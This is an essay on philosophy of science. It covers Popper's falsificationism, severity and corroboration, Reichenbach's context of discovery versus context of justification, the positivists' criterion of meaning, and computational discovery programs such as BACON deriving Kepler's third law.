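A ban on all attempts to rescue theories from conflicting evidence would have harmed astronomy. By the 1840s, Uranus was about two minutes of arc, or a fifteenth of the moon's apparent width, from where calculations based on Newton's theory placed it. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the theory and rejected the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Each calculated where such a planet would have to be. In September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of Le Verrier's position on his first night of searching.

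Le Verrier and Adams introduced the planet to save Newton's theory. Popper's rule permits this because the assumption had a consequence apart from the motion of Uranus, since astronomers could look for the planet and fail to find it. Le Verrier later proposed one or more unknown bodies close to the sun to explain why Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers looked for them for decades without success, and Einstein's theory of gravitation eventually explained the discrepancy. Popper's rule permits this assumption too, because it requires only that scientists can find out whether such an assumption is mistaken.

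Popper contrasted such cases with the *contraction hypothesis*. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through a medium called the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the earth's motion through it. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles, reflected them back and compared them. If each arm has length L, the apparatus moves at speed v through the ether and light travels at speed c, the round trips should take

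along the motion: (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²)

across the motion: (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

The first is slightly longer, so the pattern where the beams meet should shift when the apparatus turns. Michelson and Morley expected a shift of about 0.4 of a band's width and found at most a small fraction of that. George FitzGerald in 1889 and Hendrik Lorentz in 1892 independently suggested that bodies shrink along their direction of motion. If the arm shrinks from L to L√(1 − v²/c²), the two times become equal and the shift disappears. At the earth's orbital speed, the arm would shrink by five parts in a billion, and a ruler held against it would shrink with it.

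In 1934 Popper gave this as his example of an unsatisfactory assumption, saying that it had no falsifiable consequences and merely restored agreement with the experiment. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed in 1959 that this was wrong. Suppose the arms have different lengths, A along the motion and B across it. After the contraction, the two times differ by

2(A − B) / (c√(1 − v²/c²))

This difference depends on v, the apparatus's speed through the ether, which should vary as the earth rotates and orbits the sun. The contraction hypothesis alone therefore predicts that the pattern will shift over days and months. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for this shift in an experiment they published in 1932 and did not find it. Special relativity predicts no shift, because in that theory moving clocks also run slow.

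The contraction hypothesis was thus testable, and on its own it was false. Popper admitted the mistake in a note to the English edition, but added that the hypothesis is less testable than special relativity and so may still illustrate degrees of being ad hoc. The example therefore still works in a weaker form. The mistake doesn't refute the rule, which concerns what follows from an assumption, whether or not anyone has noticed it. But the rule is harder to apply than Popper suggested, since he had called the hypothesis untestable two years after physicists published a test of it.

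### The eclipse of 1919

Popper's favourite example of a good test concerned Einstein's theory of gravitation. According to the theory, the sun bends light that passes near it, so stars close to the sun in the sky should appear slightly further from it than usual. Astronomers can see such stars only during a total eclipse, so they photograph them then, photograph them again at night in another season, and compare the positions.

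For light that just grazes the sun, Einstein's theory gives a deflection of 4GM/(c²R), where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the sun's mass and radius. This comes to 1.75 seconds of arc, about a thousandth of the moon's apparent width. If light consists of particles that obey Newton's laws, the deflection is half as large, 0.87 seconds of arc. If gravity does not affect light, there is no deflection. Popper wrote that before Einstein everybody would have expected no deflection, then corrected himself in a footnote that mentions the smaller Newtonian deflection.

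British astronomers observed the eclipse of 29 May 1919 from Sobral in Brazil and the island of Príncipe off West Africa, where Arthur Eddington led the work. They used the stars' shifts to calculate the deflection at the sun's edge. The report by Frank Dyson, Eddington and Charles Davidson (1920) gave these results in seconds of arc. Each "±" figure is a probable error, meaning the true error is as likely to be larger than that figure as smaller.

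| Telescope | Measured deflection | Difference from Einstein's 1.75 | Difference from the Newtonian 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 1.98 ± 0.12 | +0.23 | +1.11 |
| Príncipe, astrographic | 1.61 ± 0.30 | −0.14 | +0.74 |
| Sobral, astrographic | 0.93 | −0.82 | +0.06 |

The first result is about two probable errors from Einstein's prediction, and chance would produce a discrepancy that large roughly one time in five. It is more than nine probable errors from the Newtonian prediction, too far for chance to be a plausible explanation. The Príncipe result also favours Einstein, but more weakly. If the Newtonian value were right, measurement errors would produce a discrepancy as large as the one observed there about one time in ten.

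The third result agrees with Newton, and the astronomers gave it little weight. They had an independent reason to doubt it, although doubting an experiment that counts against the theory looks like one of the rescues that Popper prohibits. When they developed some of the plates the night after the eclipse, before measuring any deflection, they noted that a change of focus had blurred the stars. Others could also test their suspicion. Astronomers from the Lick Observatory in California measured 1.72 ± 0.11 at an eclipse in 1922. In 1979 astronomers at Greenwich remeasured the blurred plates with a modern machine and got 1.55 ± 0.34.

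Popper was impressed by the risk in Einstein's prediction. He conceded that the instruments of 1919 could not test it conclusively, but if the predicted deflection had been clearly absent, Einstein's theory would have been refuted. He could think of no observation that would refute Adler's theory in the same way.

### Corroboration and severity

Popper calls a theory *corroborated* if it has survived severe tests. Counting a theory's successes doesn't measure how well corroborated it is. People have seen black crows far more often than they have measured the charge of the electron, yet Popper considers Robert Millikan's value for the charge better corroborated than "All crows are black", because a precise number could have turned out wrong in many more ways.

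Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, includes a technical addendum with a formula for severity. Let e be the evidence, h the theory and b the background knowledge, meaning everything scientists take for granted during the test. Then p(e, hb) is the probability of the evidence given both the theory and the background knowledge, and p(e, b) is its probability given the background knowledge alone. The severity of the test is

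S = [p(e, hb) − p(e, b)] / [p(e, hb) + p(e, b)]

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is high when the theory makes the evidence probable and the evidence would otherwise be surprising. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | With the theory | Without it | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection near 1.75 in 1919 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78 |
| The same result at a later eclipse, when astronomers expect it | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 / 1.5 = 0.07 |
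| Behaviour that fits a theory compatible with all behaviour | 1 | 1 | 0 / 2 = 0 |
| A result the theory makes unlikely | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.45 / 0.55 = −0.82 |

The second row shows why repeating a test soon adds little support. Whether evidence already known when a theory was invented also counts for less is a separate dispute. The third row explains why Adler's thousandfold experience gave his theory so little support. The formula is only as good as the probabilities put into it, which scientists can rarely do more than estimate for real theories. In 1934 Popper wrote that corroboration could not be calculated numerically. He later decided that it could be defined numerically, but still thought that the definition could not be applied in practice to existing theories.

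Popper argues that corroboration is not the probability that a theory is true. "All bodies attract one another by Newton's law" implies "All planets attract one another by Newton's law", so on any evidence the first statement cannot be more probable than the second. Somebody who wanted only high probability should therefore say as little as possible. But the first statement is open to many more tests, including tests on tides, comets and falling apples, so it can become better corroborated.

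The argument shows that the two measures differ, but not that surviving a test leaves a theory's probability unchanged. By Bayes' theorem, evidence multiplies a theory's probability by p(e, hb)/p(e, b), the ratio of the two quantities Popper compares. In the first row of the table the ratio is 8, so a theory that began with a probability of 1 per cent would rise to 8 per cent. Popper avoids this conclusion by holding that every universal law has probability zero in an unlimited universe, so multiplying that probability by 8 still gives zero. Anyone who gives a law even a small probability at the start can treat passing severe tests as support for its truth.

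### Criticism in place of justification

In the preface to *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper says that theories may survive tests but "can never be positively justified", either as certain or as probable. This makes "context of justification" an odd name for what he describes, the testing of theories. In 1934 he asked whether a statement can be justified, but his answer for theories is no. In a later note to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he says he would now ask how we can best criticise our theories, "rather than defend them against doubt". "Context of criticism" or "context of appraisal" would fit his view better, but the usual name is harmless if it is understood to include evidence against a theory.

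The disagreement is about more than the name. Engineers who build a bridge rely on well-tested mechanics, and they seem to need a reason to think the mechanics will keep working. Past tests give them one only if past success is some guide to the future, and Popper rejects that inductive step. He imagines a friendly critic who congratulates him on solving the problem of induction after all, by eliminating false theories until the true or probable one remains. He replies that infinitely many rivals always survive elimination. Scientists "accept" the most testable survivor only in the sense of choosing it for further criticism.

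This describes research well, since a physicist can work on a theory without believing it, but it does not help the engineers, who have finished criticising and have to build. Popper can say that they have nothing better to rely on than the best-tested theory. That is true, but it does not explain why the best-tested theory is better than an untested one. He raises a related question, why we are so often lucky with our theories, and says that no falsifiable theory could answer it.

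### The requirement of sincerity

Popper's formula for severity does not prevent cheating, because someone can get a high value by counting only the results that fit a theory. In an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper therefore says that evidence corroborates a theory only if it reports the results of "our sincere efforts to overthrow" it, using the severest tests we can design. He admits that nobody can express this requirement in a formula.

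Sincerity is a state of mind, and Popper had excluded states of mind from the logic of science. Suppose two physicists do the same experiment and get the same result, but one hopes to refute the theory and the other hopes to confirm it. If only the first has corroborated it, the appraisal of the theory depends on psychology. Eddington is a real example of the problem, because he was convinced of Einstein's theory before he went to Príncipe. Yet his plates could have shown a deflection of 0.87 arcseconds or none, whatever he hoped.

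One answer is that sincerity is a proxy for facts about how people choose and report tests. Suppose a false theory has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests of this kind has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). If she reports only the success, readers will think the theory survived a severe test, when it would probably have passed at least one of the 20 even if false. Leaving out the other 19 results misleads readers, and would mislead them just as much if she had lost those results by accident. Popper notes that believers in induction face a similar problem, since they require the evidence to include everything scientists have observed, and no formula can guarantee that either.

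Another answer, which Popper gives in the preface to the English edition, is that few of us try as hard as we can to overthrow our own solutions, but others will fortunately criticize them if we do not. A biased experimenter does little damage if rivals can repeat the work and see all the results.

These answers remove most of the psychology but leave a role for history. Two identical reports of a successful test can deserve different weight if one researcher tried a single test and the other tried 20. Nobody can learn this from the theory and the reported evidence alone, so appraising a theory requires some knowledge of how people tested it, though not of how they thought of it.

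## The same separation among the logical positivists

Like Popper, Reichenbach (1938) left the thinking behind a theory to psychologists. He began *Experience and Prediction*, published four years after Popper's book, by asking what philosophers of knowledge should study that psychologists and sociologists do not.

A sociologist might report that astronomers build observatories to watch the stars, and also that many of them are musical. Only the first fact concerns the content of astronomy, which is what matters to *epistemology*, the philosophical study of knowledge. But epistemologists can't just describe how astronomers think, because real thinking is vague and skips steps. Reichenbach therefore wanted epistemologists to produce a rational reconstruction, which keeps the starting point and conclusion of someone's thinking and fills in orderly steps between them.

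To explain this, he pointed to the familiar difference between how mathematicians find a theorem and how they present it to the public. He called the finding the "context of discovery" and the presentation the "context of justification". He added that a published proof only approximates the context of justification, since authors abbreviate and leave traces of their motives.

### Three tasks for philosophers

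Reichenbach gave epistemology a descriptive, a critical and an advisory task. He explained them abstractly, but Kekulé's benzene ring can serve as an example.

The *descriptive* task is to write the reconstruction. It would omit the snakes and argue for a ring of six equivalent positions from the numbers of isomers that chemists had found.

The *critical* task is to judge that argument. In 1869 the chemist Albert Ladenburg, who had worked with Kekulé, pointed out that a triangular prism with a carbon atom at each corner would give the same numbers of isomers. The isomer counts therefore support the ring but do not rule out the prism. Someone reconstructing Kekulé's case may not fill this gap with evidence Kekulé lacked, because Reichenbach required a reconstruction to correspond to the scientist's actual thought. Reichenbach took the term "rational reconstruction" from Carnap's *The Logical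 Structure of the World* (1928), but Aufrecht explains that Carnap's reconstructions contain only valid steps, while Reichenbach's include the scientist's mistakes.

The *advisory* task concerns choices that are neither true nor false. Chemists who set the atomic weight of hydrogen at 1 and those who set oxygen at 100 did not disagree about any fact. Reichenbach called such choices conventions. Other choices, such as what science is for, lead to permanently different systems, and he called these *volitional bifurcations*. A philosopher cannot prove a choice, but she can recommend it and work out what it commits people to. For example, physicists who insist on Euclid's geometry may have to accept strange forces that distort all bodies alike. If she only lists such commitments and leaves the choice to others, she has returned to the critical task.

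### Where Reichenbach drew the line

On the usual reading, Reichenbach's distinction separates psychology from everything philosophers do, so philosophers decide whether a theory is justified within the context of justification. Aufrecht argues that Reichenbach was instead distinguishing two kinds of description, the psychologist's account of how people actually think and the philosopher's reconstruction of that thinking. Reichenbach introduced the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" while explaining the descriptive task of philosophy. He turned to the critical task in the next paragraph and did not use the terms again for more than 300 pages. If Aufrecht is right, criticism is not part of the context of justification, and a critic may find that the reasoning reconstructed there is unjustified.

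Aufrecht's reading fits the order of the passage well. It fits less well with Reichenbach's remark there that epistemology is "only occupied in constructing the context of justification", because on her reading that would leave two of his three tasks outside epistemology. Reichenbach's later essay *The Philosophical Significance of the Theory of Relativity* also supports the usual reading. In it he wrote that philosophers analyse a completed theory, including the relationships that establish its validity, and he equated this with an interest in the context of justification. He probably began with something like the distinction Aufrecht describes and later used the words more loosely, as most philosophers have.

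Schiemann, in *Criticizing a Difference of Contexts*, objects that the word "context" suggests two separate regions, whereas origin and validity are two aspects of every piece of knowledge.

### What he wanted it for

Schiemann argues in *Inductive Justification and Discovery* that Reichenbach was trying to secure a subject for philosophy. This was difficult because Reichenbach thought scientists already reasoned inductively, so they could presumably check their own reasoning. According to Schiemann, the subject left for philosophy is the justification of induction itself, which requires a philosophical argument because no experiment can justify induction without assuming what it is meant to prove.

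Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, also finds a social purpose in the separation. Reichenbach wanted scientists to adopt ideas freely but submit them to "control", by which he meant checking, as in the German *kontrollieren*. People can check one another's claims only if they share a language, and philosophers who make its terms precise help create the public that does the checking. Neurath used the word in the same way when he described metaphysics as uncontrolled assertion. Richardson admits that his evidence is more suggestive than conclusive, but if he is right, Reichenbach's aim was very close to Popper's combination of free speculation and strict tests.

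Aufrecht reports the philosopher Don Howard's more political suggestion that Reichenbach's separation can be read as a reply to Neurath. Neurath held that evidence leaves scientists some choice between theories and that politics inevitably influences the choice. The separation also answers the Nazi attack on "Jewish science", since a theory's validity does not depend on who proposed it. As an exile, Reichenbach had reason to want such an answer, but he names neither Neurath nor the Nazis when he introduces the terms, and the case is circumstantial.

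### Happy guesses and discovery machines

Other members of the movement used the separation to say what philosophers of science should work on. In the mid-1930s Carnap complained that traditional epistemology mixed psychological questions with logical ones, and proposed replacing it with a "logic of science" that dealt only with the logical ones. Feigl, looking back in 1970, wrote that tracing a theory's origins and the conditions in which people accepted it is quite different from reconstructing its structure and its testing.

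Carl Hempel, who had studied with Reichenbach in Berlin, brought the idea to many students through his textbook *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966). He wrote that scientists invent theories to account for facts rather than derive them from facts. He called good inventions "happy guesses", a phrase he credited to Whewell, and gave Kekulé's dream as an example. In his view, scientists may invent freely because they accept no theory until it has passed critical scrutiny.

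Hempel also argued that no mechanical rule can lead from data to theories, because theories usually contain terms that do not occur in the data. Dalton's measurements, for instance, concerned the weights of substances, and a rule that only rearranged statements about weights would never produce the word "atom". This is a good argument against rules of that kind, but it does not exclude a procedure that introduces new terms by trial and error and then tests the results.

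In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap agreed that nobody could build a machine that takes in observations and produces the right hypothesis. But given both, he thought, one might calculate how strongly the observations support the hypothesis. A year later Reichenbach wrote, in a passage that Schiemann quotes, that no logical rules exist for building a "discovery machine" to take over "the creative function of the genius". Like Popper's talk of an irrational element, this is an opinion about invention, and the separation of the two contexts does not depend on it.

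Reichenbach had not always held to the separation so firmly. In 1935 he wrote both that discovery could hardly be rationalized and that the construction of hypotheses ought to be. In *Experience and Prediction* he insisted that he made no claim about how scientists find theories, then claimed that their procedure matches the rules of induction "in a surprisingly high degree". He knew that scientists described it differently. When he asked Einstein how he had found relativity, Einstein answered that he had been strongly convinced of the harmony of the universe. Reichenbach regarded such convictions as a mythology that discoverers may need, and thought that they were really using induction. Schiemann notes that in none of his examples did Reichenbach claim that a scientist had found a theory by induction. A logician may be able to connect the facts with the theory afterwards, but this is no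 evidence that the discoverer made the same connection.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, advocates of the distinction held that philosophy sets norms for science and that only justification is subject to such norms. They therefore excluded discovery from philosophy. The Kekulé case does not justify going that far. His daydream is not evidence for the benzene ring, but philosophers may still learn something from how he worked between 1862 and 1872.

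### What Popper and the positivists shared

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Popper and most logical positivists with completing the shift from methods for generating theories to tests of their consequences. They agreed that a theory's origin does not settle its validity and that psychology is not logic. They differed on other points, and the positivists also differed among themselves.

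| Question | Popper | Reichenbach | Carnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a theory's origin settle whether it is valid? | No | No | No |
| Who studies how people think of theories? | Psychologists | Psychologists | Psychologists |
| How does evidence bear on a theory? | By deduction alone | By induction | By induction, as a branch of logic (from the 1940s) |
| What does a theory gain by passing a test? | Corroboration, which is not a probability | A higher probability | A higher degree of confirmation |
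| What is metaphysics? | Untestable, but meaningful and sometimes useful | Meaningless | Meaningless as a claim about the world |

### Induction as a wager

Reichenbach accepted Hume's conclusion that nobody can prove that induction will work, but he argued that using it is reasonable anyway. Suppose an event has happened in m of the first n cases. His rule is to bet that it will go on happening in the proportion m/n, and to correct the bet as new cases come in. If the proportion settles down to some value in the long run, then by the definition of a limit, m/n will eventually come as close to that value as anyone likes and stay that close. If it never settles down, there is no value for any method to find. So induction will succeed if success is possible at all.

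Feigl called this a *vindication*. We *validate* a rule by deriving it from a more basic one, and vindicate it by showing that it suits our purpose. Schiemann compares the argument to Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because only believers stand to gain if God exists.

Popper left the engineers without a reason to trust well-tested mechanics. Reichenbach's argument allows them to build on it as their best bet, though he warned that the whole of knowledge remains a "blind posit". But he promises success only in the long run. Another rule might estimate the frequency as m/n + 100/n. After a million cases the extra term is only 0.0001, so this rule reaches the same value in the end. After 200 cases the term is 0.5, and the two rules give very different estimates. Reichenbach preferred the plain ratio as the simplest, but its simplicity does not show that it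 is nearer the truth after 200 cases, when the engineers have to build. Kelly (1991), in *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery*, traces to his argument the field known as learning theory, which combines Reichenbach's standards of inductive success with logic and the theory of computation.

Reichenbach also thought induction could choose between laws that fit the same data, which Popper denied. If a ball falls 1, 4 and 9 units in 1, 2 and 3 seconds, a physicist could join the three points with straight lines and correct them as new measurements arrived. But the ball's speed would then jump from 3 to 5 units per second at the second measurement. The smooth curve d = t² fits the same points and makes the speed change steadily, so Reichenbach regarded choosing it as a better use of the same inductive method. Requiring the speed to change steadily also excludes curves that swing wildly between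 the points.

It does not exclude the law d = t² + 0.1(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), which never differs from d = t² by more than 0.04 between the first second and the third. At 10 seconds, however, this law gives about 150, while d = t² gives 100. Reichenbach conceded that observations alone do not justify extending a curve far beyond them. Physicists who do so must have other evidence, and otherwise should admit that they don't know. Here he was closer to Popper than either of them suggested, since both denied that the three measurements establish a law for all times.

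### What a passed test gives

Popper admired Einstein's prediction, tested during the eclipse of 1919, because it was so risky. But Reichenbach thought the theory was a great discovery before anyone tested it, because the known facts already supported it. In his view, this support distinguished Einstein from a clairvoyant. Einstein saw that a gravitational field and an accelerated motion are always equivalent, and Reichenbach says that the bending of light "followed immediately" from this.

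In 1911 Einstein derived the bending of light from the equivalence principle alone and got the Newtonian value, roughly half of what he later predicted. The full 1.75 seconds of arc came from the completed theory of 1915. The eclipse expedition therefore tested the part of the prediction that Reichenbach's inductive argument did not supply. Reichenbach could still say that other facts, such as the motion of Mercury, supported the completed theory, but the example fits Popper's view better.

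For Reichenbach, tests differ from earlier evidence only in degree, since both make a theory more or less probable. His example was the speed of light, which measurements from the 1920s put at 299,796 kilometres per second with an average error of 4. He took this to mean that the true value had a two-thirds probability of lying between 299,792 and 299,800. He admitted that assigning a probability to a whole theory is harder. One could ask what share of comparable theories have succeeded, but the answer depends on whether one counts all scientific theories, all physical theories or only recent ones, and nobody had the statistics. He thought better records might remove this difficulty. Popper thought that no statistics of this kind would measure what matters about a theory.

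Carnap's later work conceded part of Popper's case, because in his main system of the 1940s a universal law does have probability zero in an unlimited universe. In the simplest case, after n swans, all of them white, the probability that the next m swans are also white is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 98 white swans, the probability that the next one will be white is 99/100. The probability that the next 9,801 will all be white is 99/9,900, or 1 per cent, and it falls towards zero as the number of future swans grows. Carnap replied that people rarely need a universal law. An engineer cares about a particular bridge, not all bridges in the universe, and the probability for the next case can be high.

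Popper objected that false laws can score well on this measure. The first tail refutes "Every toss of this coin lands heads", yet about half the tosses land heads, so the probability that the next one will fit the law stays near one-half. This objection is decisive against using the figure to grade laws. But Carnap's figure is still a sensible answer to the engineer's question, which Popper did not answer.

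### The criterion of meaning

The dispute over metaphysics centered on the *verification criterion*. In its early, strict form, this rule held that a statement about the world has meaning only if experience could conclusively verify it. In 1932 Carnap applied this approach to a sentence by the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, "the nothing itself nothings". The sentence is grammatical, but it treats "nothing" as the name of a thing, and no experience would verify it. Carnap concluded that metaphysicians express an attitude to life, as composers do, but believe they are stating facts.

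Popper objected that the criterion destroys physics along with metaphysics, since experience can never conclusively verify a law of nature. Schlick accepted this and held that laws are not genuine statements but rules for making predictions. That saves the criterion but means that no law can be false, since rules can only be useful or useless. Yet Kepler gave up circular orbits because he found that planets do not move in circles.

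Reichenbach also rejected strict verification, for a similar reason. Neuber explains in *Reichenbach* (2021) that a claim about a physical object has endlessly many observable consequences, including future ones, so no finite list of observations can cover them all. Reichenbach proposed instead that a statement has meaning if possible observations would give it some degree of probability, and that two statements mean the same if every possible observation would make them equally probable. He regarded this as the difference between his own empiricism and Viennese positivism.

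By then members of the Vienna Circle were revising their criterion of meaning themselves. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37), Carnap gave up conclusive verification and required only that observations be able to confirm a statement to some degree. Laws such as "All copper conducts electricity" then count as meaningful again, because each successful test confirms them a little.

It was difficult to find a criterion of meaning that readmitted laws without readmitting everything else. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer suggested in 1936 that a statement has meaning if, together with other premises, it implies an observation that those premises do not imply alone. Hempel showed in 1950 that this excludes little. For example, "The Absolute is perfect" passes because, together with the premise "If the Absolute is perfect, this apple is red", it implies that the apple is red, which the premise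 alone does not.

The positivists also could not use falsifiability as their criterion of meaning. "There are no sea serpents" is falsifiable but its negation is not, so the criterion would make the negation meaningless, and a meaningful sentence cannot have a meaningless negation. This objection does not apply to Popper, who never used falsifiability to separate sense from nonsense.

Popper's charge was therefore right about the criterion of the early 1930s but not about later versions. He argued that Carnap's version admits too much, and he constructed a sentence saying that an all-knowing and all-powerful spirit exists, using only terms that he thought Carnap's language would have to allow.

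The dispute mattered less for working scientists than its tone suggests. Reichenbach did not object to a physicist's faith in the harmony of the universe as long as nobody presented it as philosophy, and he granted that such faith can help in finding theories. The positivists also required only that a test be possible in principle. Schlick's example was a mountain on the far side of the moon, which no one had seen in the 1930s. By that standard, physical claims such as those of string theory are not meaningless merely because no present experiment can test them. Popper, unlike the strict positivists, could say that Democritus's doctrine of atoms was already a claim about the world, possibly a true one, before anybody knew how to test it.

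### How they received Popper's book

Although Popper presented himself as an opponent of the Vienna Circle, his book came out in a series that Schlick edited with the physicist Philipp Frank. Reichenbach and Carnap both reviewed it in 1935 in *Erkenntnis*, the journal they edited together, and reached nearly opposite verdicts.

Reichenbach was hostile to Popper's work. He saw no progress in it on the problem of induction, and he defended the probability of theories against Popper's criticism. Schiemann reports that Reichenbach also refused to believe scientists who said they had found their theories without induction. This was a strange argument for him to use. If a theory's validity does not depend on how somebody found it, then Popper's account of testing does not depend on that either, and scientists' reports of how they made their discoveries cannot be used to settle his dispute with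 Popper.

Carnap praised the book. Three years earlier he had endorsed Popper's view that scientists may stop testing at any convenient statement but can always resume, and he now suggested that Popper, in trying to make his position clear, had exaggerated his distance from the Circle. This was fair on the separation of discovery from justification, and Carnap was about to soften his own position on the criterion of meaning. It became less true on induction, as Carnap spent much of the next three decades building the kind of inductive logic that Popper considered impossible.

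## The view that discovery has a logic of its own

Popper and the positivists left the invention of theories to psychologists, but some philosophers wanted to study it. In the 1920s and 1930s, the American mathematician Robert Carmichael and a few others looked for *heuristics*, rules of thumb that make finding a solution more likely but don't guarantee it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their attempts were scattered and soon overshadowed by the context distinction. *Discovery, logic of* (Nickles 1998) dates the revival of interest to the late 1950s. By then, historians were learning more about how scientists had worked, and advances in symbolic logic had led to computers and artificial intelligence.

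Most defenders of a logic of discovery agreed with Popper that no procedure turns data into true theories. They claimed that scientists can have good reasons for proposing a theory before anyone tests it, and that some ways of looking for theories work better than others. They used "logic" in a looser sense than Popper did, to mean reasoning that people can describe and improve.

### From a puzzling fact to a kind of hypothesis

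The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson made the best-known case of this sort in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He complained that philosophers who study only testing start with the hypothesis already supplied, as a recipe for trout starts with the trout. He wanted to know how scientists catch it. His answer came from Charles Sanders Peirce, an earlier American philosopher, who described a form of reasoning called *abduction* or *retroduction*. In Hanson's version it has three steps:

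1. Scientists meet some surprising facts.
2. The facts would not be surprising if a hypothesis of a certain type were true.
3. So there is good reason to work out a hypothesis of that type.

Hanson's main example was Kepler's work on Mars. Kepler began with a circular orbit, as astronomers had for centuries. When he adjusted the circle to give roughly the right distances from the sun, some of the planet's directions came out wrong by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the moon's apparent width. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations were too accurate for Kepler to blame the error on them. He then calculated the planet's distance from the sun at several points and found that Mars came inside the circle at the sides of its orbit. Those short distances are the surprising fact. They would be expected if the orbit were some kind of oval, so Kepler had good reason to study ovals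 rather than, for example, the planet's red colour, which would not have explained the distances.

This reasoning leads to a type of curve, but Kepler still had to find the right one. He spent a long time on an egg shape, which was wrong. He found that the orbit, at its narrowest, lies inside the circle by 0.00429 of the radius. He then happened to notice that the secant of 5°18′, an angle he already used in his theory of Mars, is 1.00429. Luck helped him, though hardly anyone else alive would have recognised the number. He wrote that he felt as if he had woken from sleep. The match gave him a rule for the planet's distances from the Sun, and after more work he saw that the rule makes the orbit an ellipse.

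Philosophers have raised several objections to Hanson's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that his reconstruction of Kepler's reasoning is historically inaccurate. His schema is also too permissive, since many hypotheses can explain the same facts. For example, an egg-shaped orbit and an elliptical one both make the short distances unsurprising.

The most damaging objection is that the hypothesis already appears in the second step. Somebody has to think of ovals before they can notice that an oval would explain the distances. Alai (2004), in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, therefore regards abduction as a logic of *pursuit*, which concerns whether an idea deserves further work, rather than a logic of discovery. This seems right. Hanson showed that Kepler could have good reasons to take ovals seriously before he had a successful theory, but Popper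 had already allowed that philosophers could reconstruct how scientists judge their ideas. Refuting Popper's claim about invention would require describing a procedure that produces the hypothesis.

### Simon's answer to Popper

Herbert Simon was an American economist, psychologist and pioneer of artificial intelligence. Downes, in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, describes him as an early advocate of rational discovery against both Popper and the logical empiricists. In *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (1973), Simon rejected Popper's claim that invention is beyond logical analysis. He limited his argument to one kind of discovery, finding a pattern in existing data.

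One of his examples is a sequence of letters that begins ABMCDMEFM. Suppose someone looks for a rule that works in groups of three, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet from one group to the next. Each of the three positions has 26 possible steps, counting zero, so there are 26³ = 17,576 possible rules. A person could try them one at a time, but it is much quicker to take each position separately, which needs only three comparisons. The first letters, A, C and E, move two places each time, as do the second letters, B, D and F. The third letter, M, does not move.

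Both methods find the same rule, but the second needs far less work, so anyone who wants to find patterns of this kind has a reason to use it. Simon called such advice a norm of discovery. Like advice on how to win at chess, the norm applies only to people who have the goal. A logician can establish it by counting the alternatives, without knowing how anybody's mind works.

Simon argued that finding the rule does not require induction. The rule describes nine letters already on the page, and it would describe them correctly even if the tenth letter were Q. To learn whether the pattern continues, scientists have to look at more letters. Popper's objection to induction concerns the step from observed cases to unobserved ones, and searching for patterns in given data does not involve that step.

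This answer works for the letters because the example fixes in advance which rules are possible, but nobody has a list of the possible laws of nature. If a scientist recommends a method in a new field because it worked in older ones, she assumes that the new field resembles them, and so relies on induction again. Simon can still say that some methods are more efficient for a given class of patterns, but scientists have to guess which class nature's laws belong to.

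Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) write in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* that there is no assembly line for scientific truth. They distinguish *strong methods*, which experts tailor to a familiar kind of problem, from *weak methods*, which work in many fields because they need little prior knowledge. One weak method is to produce possible solutions and test each of them. Another is to revise the last attempt based on how it failed. Scientists have no strong methods for unfamiliar problems, so problem solving in a scientific revolution looks more like a novice's than an expert's. On this account, the groping that Popper took for an irrational element is a search by people who do not yet know much about where to look.

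### How BACON reached Kepler's third law

Pat Langley, a computer scientist who worked with Simon, began a series of programs in the late 1970s called BACON, after Francis Bacon. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give the three rules that the program uses to relate two quantities:

- If one quantity rises as the other rises, calculate their ratio.
- If one quantity rises as the other falls, calculate their product.
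- If a quantity is nearly the same in every case, propose that it always has this value.

The program treats each new ratio or product as another column of measurements, so it can apply the rules again to the results.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit, P. This table gives the distances Kepler used in 1618, in units of the earth's distance, as listed by Heeffer in *Models of Scientific Discovery*. The periods are modern values in years.

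| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.388 | 0.241 | 1.611 | 0.625 | 1.007 |
| Venus | 0.724 | 0.615 | 1.177 | 0.852 | 1.003 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.001 |
| Jupiter | 5.200 | 11.862 | 0.438 | 2.280 | 0.999 |
| Saturn | 9.510 | 29.457 | 0.323 | 3.070 | 0.991 |

BACON's rules lead through the table from left to right:

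1. P rises as D rises, so the program calculates the ratio D/P. It falls from 1.611 to 0.323.
2. D rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. This rises from 0.625 to 3.070.
3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two and gets D³/P². All six values lie within 1 per cent of 1.
4. If the programmers have set the allowance for error at 1 per cent, the program proposes that D³/P² is the same for every planet.

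This is Kepler's law, that the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the distance. If the allowance were half a per cent, the program would reject the law because of Mercury and Saturn and go on multiplying columns.

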